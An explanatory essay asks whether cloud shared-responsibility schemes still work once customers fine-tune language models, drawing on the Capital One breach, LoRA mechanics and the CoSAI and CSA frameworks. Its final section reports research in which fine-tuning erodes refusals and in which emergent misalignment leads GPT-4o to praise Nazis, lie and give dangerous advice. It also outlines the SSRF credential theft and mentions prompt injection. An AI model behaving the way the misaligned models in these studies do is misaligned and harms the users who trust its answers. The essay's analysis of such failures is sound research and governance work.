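# Does the cloud shared responsibility model break down for fine-tuned models?

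## How cloud security divides responsibility, and what fine-tuning is

Cloud computing means renting computers, storage and software over the internet from a company that owns and runs the machines. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft are two of the largest providers. An organisation that runs its own machines must secure them itself, whereas a cloud customer shares that work with its provider. The industry divides the work using the shared responsibility model, in which each party is responsible for securing the layers it controls.

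Language models make this division of responsibility harder to apply. An organisation can take a model that another company trained, train it further on its own examples and run the result on rented machines. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model itself. Whether the division still works for a fine-tuned model depends on the assumptions behind it.

### Who secures what

AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes AWS responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, network and virtualisation layer (the software that lets many customers share one physical machine). The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it installs, stores or configures on top. Microsoft divides responsibility in much the same way, but starts with what the customer is responsible for under every type of cloud service: its data, endpoints (the devices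 that connect to the service), accounts and access management.

Who handles everything between those fixed ends depends on how much the customer rents. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents a bare virtual machine, such as one from AWS's EC2, and must patch the guest operating system that runs inside it. With platform as a service, the cloud provider patches the operating system, as Sisodia and Khan (2022) explain in *Understanding the Shared Responsibilities Model in Cloud Services*, and the customer secures the application it has written. With software as a service, the cloud provider runs the application too, but the customer must still control who has access, for example by closing the accounts of employees who leave.

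For example, in AWS's storage service, S3, AWS runs the operating system and the storage software. The customer decides who may read each "bucket" of files and whether to encrypt them. A bucket that the whole internet can read is therefore the customer's mistake, even though the disks belong to AWS.

The division is simple to state, but customers still misunderstand it. Sisodia and Khan cite a 2020 Oracle and KPMG survey in which only 18 percent of respondents said they completely understood their duties for every type of cloud service. Education can address this confusion, but the problem is harder when both parties understand the division and it still doesn't make clear who is responsible.

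### What the division takes for granted

Neither AWS nor Microsoft states what must be true for the division of responsibility to work, so the four assumptions that follow are inferences from how it operates.

Separation is the assumption that a customer's settings don't change the component the provider supplies. A customer who forgets a patch or opens the wrong network port weakens its own virtual machine, but the virtualisation layer underneath runs the same code as before. AWS can therefore remain responsible for that layer without knowing what the customer did.

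The second assumption is sameness. Because the component does not change, every customer uses the same one. AWS says that a customer "fully inherits" its physical and environmental controls, and it offers customers its compliance documents to use in their own reviews. One audit of a data centre can serve thousands of customers only if they all use the data centre that the auditor examined.

Inspection means that each party can examine what it is responsible for. A customer can list its own permissions, read its firewall rules and check which patches it has installed. It cannot inspect the data centre, but the provider is responsible for that.

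The last assumption is that the cause of a failure can be traced to either the provider's side or the customer's. Without this traceability, each party would still know its routine duties, but the division would not settle who pays when something goes wrong.

Separation is the most important of the four. If customers' settings could rewrite the supplied component, each customer would be running a different version. The shared audit would then cover none of those versions, and either the provider or the customer could have caused a fault in one.

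### The Capital One breach

People disputed the line between the provider's and the customer's responsibility well before anyone applied it to language models. In March 2019 an intruder began copying credit card applicants' records from Capital One, an American bank that kept its data on AWS. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), which an FBI agent swore that July against a former AWS engineer, describes the theft as three commands. A misconfigured firewall let the commands reach one of the bank's servers. The first obtained credentials for an account whose name ended in "WAF-Role", after the web application firewall. The second used those credentials to list the bank's more than 700 storage buckets. The third copied the data in the buckets that the account had permission to read.

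Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019) identifies the part of the cloud system that handed over the credentials, which the complaint does not. Every EC2 machine can query a small "metadata service" at a fixed internal address, and the service returns data that includes temporary credentials for the role attached to the machine. Only software on the machine can reach that address, so the intruder tricked the firewall running there into making the request and passing back the reply. This technique is called server-side request forgery. It did so much damage because the bank had given the firewall's role permission to list and read the files in any bucket.

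The theft thus involved both a customer's errors and a platform's default, and AWS and two senators emphasized different causes. CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services* quotes an August 2019 letter in which AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, blamed the bank's firewall error and overly broad permissions. Schmidt called the request forgery one of several ways the intruder could have reached the data once past the firewall. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote that Google had built in protection against such forgeries since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017, and that Amazon knew or should have known of the weakness. In *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, published by Wyden's office, they conclude that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft.

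Wyden had already argued more generally, in a letter that Compliance Alliance quotes, that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, it is time to ask whether the technology needs to be safer. Schmidt replied that AWS knew of no other noteworthy compromise of its customers by this technique. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) later alleged that the same scheme had taken data from more than 30 organisations that rented servers from the same cloud company. That supports Wyden's argument, because it makes one bank's carelessness seem a less likely explanation. But the indictment also attributes the intrusions to customers' misconfigured firewalls, as AWS had done with Capital One.

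In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the metadata service. The first version answered a plain request, but the second requires the caller to open a session with a PUT request, which misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on, and then to present a secret token with each further request. By default the token cannot travel beyond the machine. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* calls the older version "fully secure" and presents the new one as extra protection against customers' mistakes. AWS left both versions on by default and let customers choose. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Instance Metadata Service IMDSv2 by default* (2023), new types of machine would use only the second version from mid-2024, more than four years after its release. Later AWS security guidance warns that older machines may still run the first version,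 which it describes as "less secure than v2".

AWS could limit the harm from its customers' errors by changing the part of the system it controlled, and it eventually turned on by default a protection that had been optional. This does not prove that the original service was defective or that the new one would have stopped this intruder.

The authorities never settled how responsibility had been divided between Capital One and AWS in 2019. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) finds that the bank failed to set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud, which the bank neither admitted nor denied. The order concerns only the bank, so the absence of any finding against AWS tells us little about AWS's responsibility. Consumers sued both companies, and in September 2020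 a federal judge let claims including negligence proceed, in part or in full, against both, as Mealey's (2020) reported. Amazon then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022) records that the parties settled for $190 million while that request was pending.

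The case was less of a failure than the dispute suggests, because three of the four assumptions held. Separation held because the bank's firewall rule did not change the metadata service AWS had built. Sameness held too, which is why AWS could design one replacement for all its customers. After the event, inspection worked well. The bank ran the three commands itself, confirmed that they worked, and found the listing command in its own logs with a timestamp that matched the intruder's file. Traceability did not hold. The investigators could reconstruct the events almost command by command, but they could not use the logs to decide how to divide blame between two contributing causes, one on the bank's side and one on AWS's.

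### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine how it calculates those probabilities. Most of them are arranged in large grids called matrices. The model developer, the company that trains the model, starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in many small steps until the model predicts its training text well. Further training makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests. The result is the base model. Nobody can read a matrix of weights the way an administrator reads a firewall rule to see what it permits.

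Fine-tuning resumes the adjustment with the customer's material. In its usual, supervised form the customer supplies prompts paired with the answers it wants. For a prompt x and an answer made of pieces y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces the quantity

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model finds the desired answer improbable and falls as the answer becomes more likely. At each step the training software works out, for every weight it may change, which direction would lower L, and moves the weight slightly that way. Nothing in this procedure confines the effect to the customer's topic. The weights that help a model answer questions about insurance claims also help it answer everything else.

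The amount of material can be tiny. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company's guide for customers, sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. (OpenAI is now winding this service down. It admits no new users, and existing users can create training jobs only for the coming months, though finished models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.)

In preference training, the customer supplies two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Direct preference optimisation, a common version, widens the gap in probability between the better answer and the worse one, compared with the starting model. In reinforcement training, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

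Before supervised training, the customer can at least read every answer the model will be asked to imitate. But the customer writes only the scoring rule for reinforcement training, and the model may find ways to score well that the customer never imagined.

### Adapters

Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) notes that this works well but is costly, since many current models have tens of billions of them. The common economy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. For a single weight matrix W the formula is

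W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

Here W′ is the matrix the model uses after fine-tuning. B and A are thin matrices learned during training, r (the rank) is their smaller dimension, and α is a constant that scales the change.

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a realistic size, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. With r set to 16, B is 4,096 × 16 and A is 16 × 4,096, so each contains 65,536 numbers and the adapter contains 131,072, or 0.78% as many as W. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about a quarter of a megabyte and W about 34 megabytes.

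The change to W can still be large. The product BA is a full grid of 4,096 by 4,096, so adding it to W can alter all 16.8 million entries. The low rank restricts the pattern of the changes, which must be combinations of 16 underlying directions, but it does not limit how many entries change or by how much.

The restriction also does little to limit performance in practice. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* summarises research from Thinking Machines Lab, which sells a training service. In that research, well-configured adapters matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation. For reinforcement training, the lab's *LoRA Primer* reports equal results even at small ranks. Models that perform equally well on a task can still differ internally, however. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very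 different structures. A customer or a platform therefore cannot assume that a safety result for one method applies to the other.

With adapters, the assumption of separation still seems to hold, because the developer's weights stay frozen in one file and the customer's changes are stored in another. The documentation for blox, a machine-learning library, lists as a benefit that a user can add or remove adapters without changing the base model. This is accurate as a description of storage. Removing the adapter also restores the base model exactly without a saved copy, which is not possible after full fine-tuning.

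The model's behaviour cannot be separated as neatly. When the model runs, each adapted layer adds the output of the original weights to the output of the adapter, and later steps receive only the total. Some steps between layers also do not preserve sums. Suppose one such step passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If the base weights send it −1 and the adapter sends it 1.5, it receives 0.5 and passes on 0.5. Separately, the base weights would have given 0 and the adapter 1.5, for a total of 1.5. A model repeats operations like this an enormous number of times for every word, so there is no general way to tell which part of a harmful answer came from the developer and which from the customer.

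### What prompts and retrieval leave alone

Other ways of adapting a model fit the older division of responsibility better. A system prompt gives standing instructions that the customer places before each user's message. Document retrieval software finds relevant passages in the customer's files and adds them to the message. Both can change the answers a great deal and can go badly wrong, but they change only the model's input. If f is the model, W its weights and x the user's message, a system prompt s changes f(x; W) to f(s + x; W), whereas fine-tuning changes it to f(x; W′).

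A bad system prompt is thus similar to a bad firewall rule, because the customer wrote it and can read and delete it. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas the bank's mistake in the Capital One case did not change the metadata service. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour in ways very different from anything in the customer's examples, as in emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that sometimes appears after training on a narrow task.

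How far a customer can examine the altered component depends on what it rented. If it rents a bare machine, copies an openly published model onto it and trains the model there, it has both W and W′ and can test them against each other however it likes. If it trains through a service like OpenAI's, it uploads a file of examples and receives an identifier for calling the finished model, but the company keeps the weights. Two customers of such a service who write different system prompts for the same base model are using the same component, so the developer's tests of that component apply to both. If each customer fine-tunes the base model, the result is two new models, and the developer's tests were not run on either of them.

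## Where published AI responsibility schemes place fine-tuning

Microsoft, AWS and two industry groups have each published a scheme for dividing the security duties of AI systems. All four schemes cover fine-tuning, but they assign it to different parties, and two of them each contain statements that are hard to reconcile. Assigning responsibility is difficult partly because who holds the model depends on how the customer buys fine-tuning.

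### Three service arrangements

Some developers, including OpenAI, keep their weights secret and sell fine-tuning as a service. They also run the fine-tuned model, and the customer's software sends requests to it at a network address called a serving endpoint.

Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, as Meta does with its Llama models. A customer can tune such an open-weight model on a managed platform, such as Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker or Together AI's fine-tuning service. The platform keeps a copy of the base weights, runs the training and stores the adapter. Meta takes no part and may not know it happened.

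A customer can also tune an open-weight model itself on rented machines, for which the cloud company supplies only the infrastructure.

| Arrangement | Base weights | Training data | Adapter | Serving endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's service | Developer | Customer, with a copy at the developer | Developer | Developer |
| Open-weight model, managed platform | Public; the platform runs a copy | Customer, with a copy at the platform | Platform; some let the customer download it | Platform, or wherever the customer takes the adapter |
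| Open-weight model, rented machines | Public; the customer runs a copy | Customer | Customer | Customer |

### Closed models are getting harder to tune

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

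Because fine-tuned models are available only as long as their base models, OpenAI also scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models for removal on 23 October 2026. As a replacement for each, it recommends a newer base model, which lacks the customer's training. A customer that wants the old behaviour back must train again, and after January will have to do so outside OpenAI.

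The customer's changes can't simply move to the newer model, because training set the numbers in the adapter formula's BA to adjust one particular W. Adding them to a different W produces an untested model, if the dimensions even match. The developer also can't quietly improve a base model underneath its tuned versions, the way a cloud company patches the operating system under a customer's application, because any change to W changes every model built on it. The developer therefore has to leave the old base alone or retire it.

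How long a tuned model remains available depends on who serves it as well as who developed its base model. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Microsoft's retirement schedule lets tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano run until 14 October 2027, a year after the base model retires there and almost a year after OpenAI's removal date. Existing customers can keep training it until at least April 2027. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, by a Microsoft employee writing as davevoutila (2026), offers current customers of those two models more training time, "only on Microsoft Foundry".

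Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from Amazon and other companies, no longer has a closed model from another company that customers can fine-tune. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could tune only in AWS's Oregon region. According to AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku*, that model reached end of life on 10 September in all but six regions, which do not include Oregon. Customers can still tune Amazon's own closed models, and Amazon also sells reinforcement training for Nova 2.

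Google, by contrast, has expanded its support for fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which cover the successor to Vertex AI, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Google now also lets customers protect tuned models with encryption keys they manage themselves. These keys give customers some control over access to the stored model, but they do not reveal what the weights do.

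In May, Microsoft (2026) opened reinforcement training of GPT-5 on Foundry to customers it approves. Under the retirement schedule, only existing customers can keep training older OpenAI models after the base model retires. For most of these models, the retirement date was October 2026.

Customers can still tune closed models on all three clouds, but mostly not the newest and strongest ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models on its platform between 13 October and 18 November and has not announced tuning for any of them in its release notes.

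A new customer turned away by OpenAI will find far more open-weight models to tune than closed ones. Bedrock's list includes Llama models with up to 90 billion weights. Microsoft lets customers tune Ministral 3B, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight OSS-20B through "serverless" tuning, which doesn't require them to rent a machine. Customers can therefore tune an OpenAI model on Microsoft's platform while OpenAI shuts its own tuning service. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Llama 3.1, which customers can tune either fully or with an adapter. These catalogues don't show how many customers have switched to open-weight models.

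### From two parties to three or four

The Capital One dispute had two sides, the bank and AWS. Tuning a closed model through its developer's service also involves two parties. OpenAI, for example, is both the model developer and the platform, so if a tuned model misbehaves because of how someone trained it, the cause lies with OpenAI, the customer or both. The same is true when Google tunes Gemini for a customer or Amazon tunes Nova.

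With open-weight models, the developer and the platform provider can be different companies. Suppose a bank uses Bedrock to fine-tune Llama 3.3 on summaries of customer complaints, and the model begins to give reckless financial advice. An investigator would need information from Meta, AWS and the bank. Meta trained the base model but has not seen the bank's examples or the fine-tuned model. AWS ran the fine-tuning and stores the result, but it did not design the base model or choose the examples. The bank chose the examples without knowing in detail what Meta had trained the model on.

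A closed model can also involve three parties, as when Microsoft serves the bank a model that OpenAI developed. There is a fourth if the bank buys its complaint summariser from a software firm that tuned the model. Hosting can add another party. For example, Foundry's catalogue includes DeepSeek models that a separate company, Fireworks, sells through Microsoft's marketplace.

With open weights, the developer also loses the power to intervene. AWS could change the default version of its metadata service for new machines because it ran the service. Meta can publish a better version of Llama, but it can't remove the old one from a machine the bank rents.

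### When two parties perform the task

Microsoft's AI shared responsibility model divides an AI application into three layers. The platform layer contains the model and its infrastructure, the application layer contains the software that calls the model, and the usage layer covers how people use the application. Security duties "generally reside with whoever performs the tasks" in each layer. The customer's share varies with the type of service, as it does elsewhere in the cloud.

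That principle works when one party performs a task. But in managed fine-tuning, the customer chooses the examples and starts the job, and the platform's software computes every change to the weights. Microsoft places the weights in the platform layer, among the "specific configurations that change the behavior of the model". Tuned weights are therefore both the customer's configuration and part of the platform, and the older division of responsibility assigns those to different parties.

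Microsoft's diagram of the scheme also puts model tuning in the platform layer, next to model safety and the governance of training data. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* gives two answers about who is responsible for tuning on platform services. In describing its own duties, Microsoft says that it "shares responsibility with the customer for model design, tuning, and integration" on these services. In describing the customer's duties, it says that customers "own" the design and implementation of models, including fine-tuning, on both rented infrastructure and platform services.

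Perhaps the two statements are compatible because the customer is responsible for choosing the model, data and method, while Microsoft is responsible for running the job correctly and securing the machines. Microsoft does say that it continues to operate and secure the underlying platform, but it never explicitly divides responsibility for tuning this way. If that is all sharing means, Microsoft has accepted only the duties it owes any platform customer. After a failure, each party could cite the statement that favors it.

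The text also divides responsibility only between Microsoft and the customer. It includes no separate role for OpenAI, which trained many of the models on the platform.

Microsoft recommends that organisations begin with finished products such as Copilot and move to platform services only if those products don't meet their needs. It considers building custom models suitable for organisations with deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethical issues involved. This advice is sensible and reduces the number of customers who fine-tune, but it doesn't help those who do.

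AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts uses of AI into five scopes, according to how much of the model and its data the customer owns. In Scope 3, the customer builds an application on someone else's model, perhaps adding its own documents through retrieval. In Scope 4, the customer fine-tunes someone else's model, producing "a new, enhanced model that's specialized to your workload". AWS's example is a model that summarises patient records in the style doctors expect. In Scope 5, the customer trains a model from scratch and owns "every aspect" of it.

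The boundary between Scopes 3 and 4 is in the right place, where the customer moves from changing the input to changing the weights. By calling the result a new model, AWS also concedes that the sameness assumption no longer holds.

For AWS, the customer's resulting duties mostly concern data. The customer should keep personal information out of the training examples, classify the tuned model at the highest sensitivity of any data it was trained on, and let only people cleared for that level use it. AWS warns that if someone has a legal right to have their data erased, the only fully effective remedy is to delete the data from the training set and train a new version.

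These duties are clear and fit the older division well, because the customer knows what it put into the training file. But they cover only what a model might reveal, not other ways training might have changed it. AWS tells Scope 4 customers to model threats to both safety and data security, and the threat it discusses at length is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. AWS also tells them to check the legal terms of both the service and the model developer, thereby acknowledging that three parties are involved. The matrix does not assign responsibility for an "enhanced" model that is worse than the original in some respect nobody tested.

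### One accountable party per component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS Open, set out to end this kind of ambiguity. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*, which its governing board approved on 26 May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It breaks the layers into components and calls for "exactly one accountable party per component". CoSAI notes that AWS had published no AI shared responsibility model by that date, so it evidently doesn't count the scoping matrix as one.

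CoSAI's terms come from RACI charts, a management tool in which the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. For the component "Model Fine-tuning & Customization", CoSAI makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible. The cloud platform and the organisation that uses the system have supporting roles.

This placement is reasonable for a closed model tuned through its developer's service. OpenAI decides which models customers may tune, runs the training and keeps the result on its own systems, so it can answer for the process even though the customer chooses the examples. CoSAI probably had such services in mind, since it describes this layer as platform services that offer model serving, fine-tuning and inference through APIs.

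The same row gives an odd result for the bank that tunes Llama on Bedrock. If Meta is the model provider, it is accountable for a training run it didn't know about and couldn't have stopped, while AWS, which carried out the run, has only a supporting role.

CoSAI has a separate table for each type of cloud service. The one for AI platform services, in which CoSAI includes Bedrock, Azure AI Services and Vertex AI, lists "fine-tuning decisions" and the management of training data among the customer's duties, whereas another table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning. The platform is responsible for a catalogue of models, computing power, gateways and "basic guardrails".

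A defender of the framework could treat the decision to fine-tune and the fine-tuning itself as separate components, which works for simple failures but is harder to apply to emergent misalignment. The customer would answer for choosing to train on complaint summaries, and the model provider for what the training did to the model. This split makes the customer accountable for training on stolen records and the provider accountable if the training software corrupts a file. In emergent misalignment, however, the examples and the process can each look acceptable on their own while the combination produces a harmful model. The rule of one accountable party then requires a choice between two components that failed together.

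CoSAI's method of breaking a system down until every piece has an owner might still make the rule work. The customer could own the examples, the platform the training software, and the developer the base weights. But the tuned weights produce the behaviour, and CoSAI's tables have no row for them. Adding a row would leave the original problem of deciding who owns them, and the answer may well differ between a closed model and an open one.

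CoSAI is firmer about rented machines, where the customer has "full accountability for training data governance and model behavior". This is the framework's clearest statement about behaviour, but even here the tables are not quite consistent. An overview matrix marks the model layer on rented infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines the first label as full accountability for the customer with no default controls from the provider, and the second as a layer that the provider owns and operates. CoSAI may mean the second label to cover only what the provider supplies, but its definition is broader. Another table leaves a model's built-in guardrails with the model provider in every type of service, although a customer that retrains the weights on a rented machine may have altered those guardrails.

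How firmly responsibility is assigned also depends on how one classifies the service. CoSAI counts models that customers deploy themselves on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, as rented infrastructure. But SageMaker can also manage training jobs for customers, which looks more like a platform service. Reclassifying the same job would change who is accountable for the model's behaviour.

In CoSAI's worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-facing chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is accountable for the base model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform is accountable for isolating its tenants, the application developer for input checks and access controls, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data. CoSAI says that accountability here "traces cleanly", which is true for an unmodified model, but fine-tuning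 complicates it.

Suppose the organisation had fine-tuned the model to follow instructions in documents more faithfully, and this made it easier to trick. The provider's documentation describes the weaknesses of the base model. To find out whether the weakness came from the base model or the tuning, somebody would have to run the same attacks on both versions. If the attacks worked on both, but more often on the tuned one, there would still be only one place to name an accountable party, even though the problem had two causes.

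CoSAI explicitly leaves liability to regulation, contracts and governance policy, so it would be unfair to expect its framework to settle who pays. It also tells organisations to look for unclear boundaries, negotiate them with vendors and write the result into their agreements. A customer that did all this could remove the ambiguity for its own model, but the answer on fine-tuning would come from the negotiation rather than from CoSAI's list of questions.

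### Firms that tune only for themselves

Suppose the bank never sells its tuned model and uses it only to sort its own complaints. This case is presumably common, and AWS describes it in Scope 4, but CoSAI's roles don't fit it well.

The bank does not fit cleanly into either of CoSAI's roles of application developer and model provider. An application developer uses models unmodified or with "light customization". CoSAI's examples are prompt engineering and retrieval, which leave the weights unchanged, and the bank has done more than that. A model provider develops, trains or tunes models, which the bank does, but CoSAI ties the role to distribution. It says the role includes those who "significantly modify existing models for distribution", and it matches the role to an international standard's category for producers who develop models for distribution. The bank does not distribute its model.

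If the bank counts as the model provider, it is accountable for its own tuning, and Meta is accountable only for the base model. If the bank counts as an application developer, it is responsible for doing the tuning, but Meta remains accountable for the result. The first reading seems better because the bank chose to change the weights and can stop using them, but it requires setting aside the words about distribution.

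The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes cloud security standards, has a similar gap in the role definitions of its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025). The matrix began with 243 control objectives, which describe what an organisation should have in place, and it divides them among five roles. A model provider "develops, trains, and distributes foundational or fine-tuned AI models" on which others build. An orchestrated service provider runs the platforms that integrate and govern models, and an application provider builds end-user applications. A cloud service provider supplies the infrastructure, and an AI customer uses the services.

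These definitions handle one case better than CoSAI's do. A software firm that tunes Llama and sells the result is plainly a model provider, because the definition explicitly includes fine-tuned models. The bank that tunes a model for its own use is harder to place. It doesn't distribute the model, so it isn't clearly a model provider, and training a model goes beyond an AI customer's role of consuming one. The bank could take on both roles, but the definitions don't require this.

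The scheme defines roles and also records who owns each control. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, added a model security domain, which Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, presents as part of a significant expansion. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that the domain has 13 controls, covering model integrity, the protection of weights and the security of running models. Individual controls may therefore assign duties that the role definitions leave open.

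The guidance for model providers also helps with the assumption of sameness. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes, and lists deploying a new model as one trigger for an extra assessment. It also asks for evidence linking each model version to its training data and to the systems that use it. A firm that followed this advice would assess every tuned model as a new model and would know afterwards which training file had produced it. The record would show what the firm did, but it couldn't by itself separate the effect of the firm's examples from that of the base model.

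### Who answers for changed behaviour

The table applies each scheme to a model whose behaviour has changed because of fine-tuning. "Silent" means the scheme covers the situation but does not assign responsibility for the change to anyone.

| Scheme | Tuned through a managed service | Tuned on rented machines | Tuned only for the firm's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Microsoft and the customer share tuning in one passage; the customer owns it in another | Customer | No separate rule |
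| AWS | Silent; the customer has duties over data, access and threat modelling | Silent; same duties | Silent, although Scope 4 describes this case |
| CoSAI | Model provider accountable and application developer responsible; "fine-tuning decisions" listed under the customer | Customer, with full accountability for model behaviour | Unclear; the firm fits neither role cleanly |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A firm that distributes the tuned model takes the model provider's role | Same | Role definitions leave it open; individual controls may assign duties |

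## How narrow training produces unsafe behaviour nobody intended

A bank may fine-tune a model on complaint summaries to get better summaries, but the training can also change the model's other behaviour. Since 2023 researchers have studied these side effects by training models on harmless or narrow material and then asking them about something different. They usually find that the tuned model refuses fewer dangerous requests. Less often, they find that it gives harmful answers to harmless requests.

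### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Before and after this training, they gave each model the same 330 harmful requests, covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that received the worst score.

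| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (instructions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt can't explain the difference. The paper also showed that training on a small number of deliberately harmful examples could remove most of either model's refusals. The harmless datasets matter more here, because a customer who trains on harmful material has plainly caused the result.

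Larger learning rates (bigger changes to the weights at each step) and smaller batches generally weakened Llama-2's safety more. Adding 250 examples of safe answers to the Alpaca training data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by some of the same researchers, suggests that training on harmful examples removed the models' guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there. If harmless training works the same way, the harmful behaviour came from the developer's training, and the customer's training removed the guardrails that held it back.

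Those models are now old, but newer ones show a similar weakness. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) worked with Tulu 3, a popular collection of 939,343 training examples. They calculated each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would push a model's weights. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of known unsafe answers.

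They trained small Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on what remained and attacked them with harmful requests followed by text optimised to make the model comply. Compared with training on all of Tulu 3, the attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When another language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples for unsafe content, the Qwen rate was 47.3%, almost no improvement. Some of the examples that weaken a model therefore look harmless to a reader.

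Reddy and colleagues noticed that the removed examples included many arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run code. They stress that this pattern is only suggestive. A customer could not have predicted the pattern from common sense or a content policy.

### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals matter mainly when somebody makes a harmful request. Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported and named in 2025, also affects users who ask innocent questions.

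*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment that trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with code that had a security flaw. The users did not ask for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. After this training, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Several researchers worked on both the paper and the original experiment.

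Two control sets helped to isolate the cause. One paired similar requests with 6,000 secure answers. In the other, the user asked for insecure code for an educational purpose. Neither produced the effect in the original tests. The educational set is more informative because the model still learned to write insecure code but was no longer deceiving the user, so the implied intention behind the answers seemed to matter more than the flaws in the code.

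The main test used eight open-ended prompts. One asked how to make a quick buck, another said the user was bored, and others asked the model to choose dinner guests from history or make a single wish. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but the researchers had picked these eight prompts for their interesting results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. The lower figure is fairer, although even those questions do not represent what a bank's customers would ask.

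In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) trained four base models on the same secure and insecure code. They asked each version the eight original questions 30 times, and GPT-4o rated how aligned each answer was on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Base model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between secure and insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
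| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

The same insecure examples lowered GPT-4.1's score almost twice as much as GPT-4o's, although the two models started with nearly equal scores. Even training on secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, while it slightly raised GPT-4o's. Part of the difference between the GPT and Qwen models may come from the training service, since the researchers tuned the GPT models through OpenAI and the Qwen models with adapters on Tinker. The service can't explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, because both were tuned through OpenAI.

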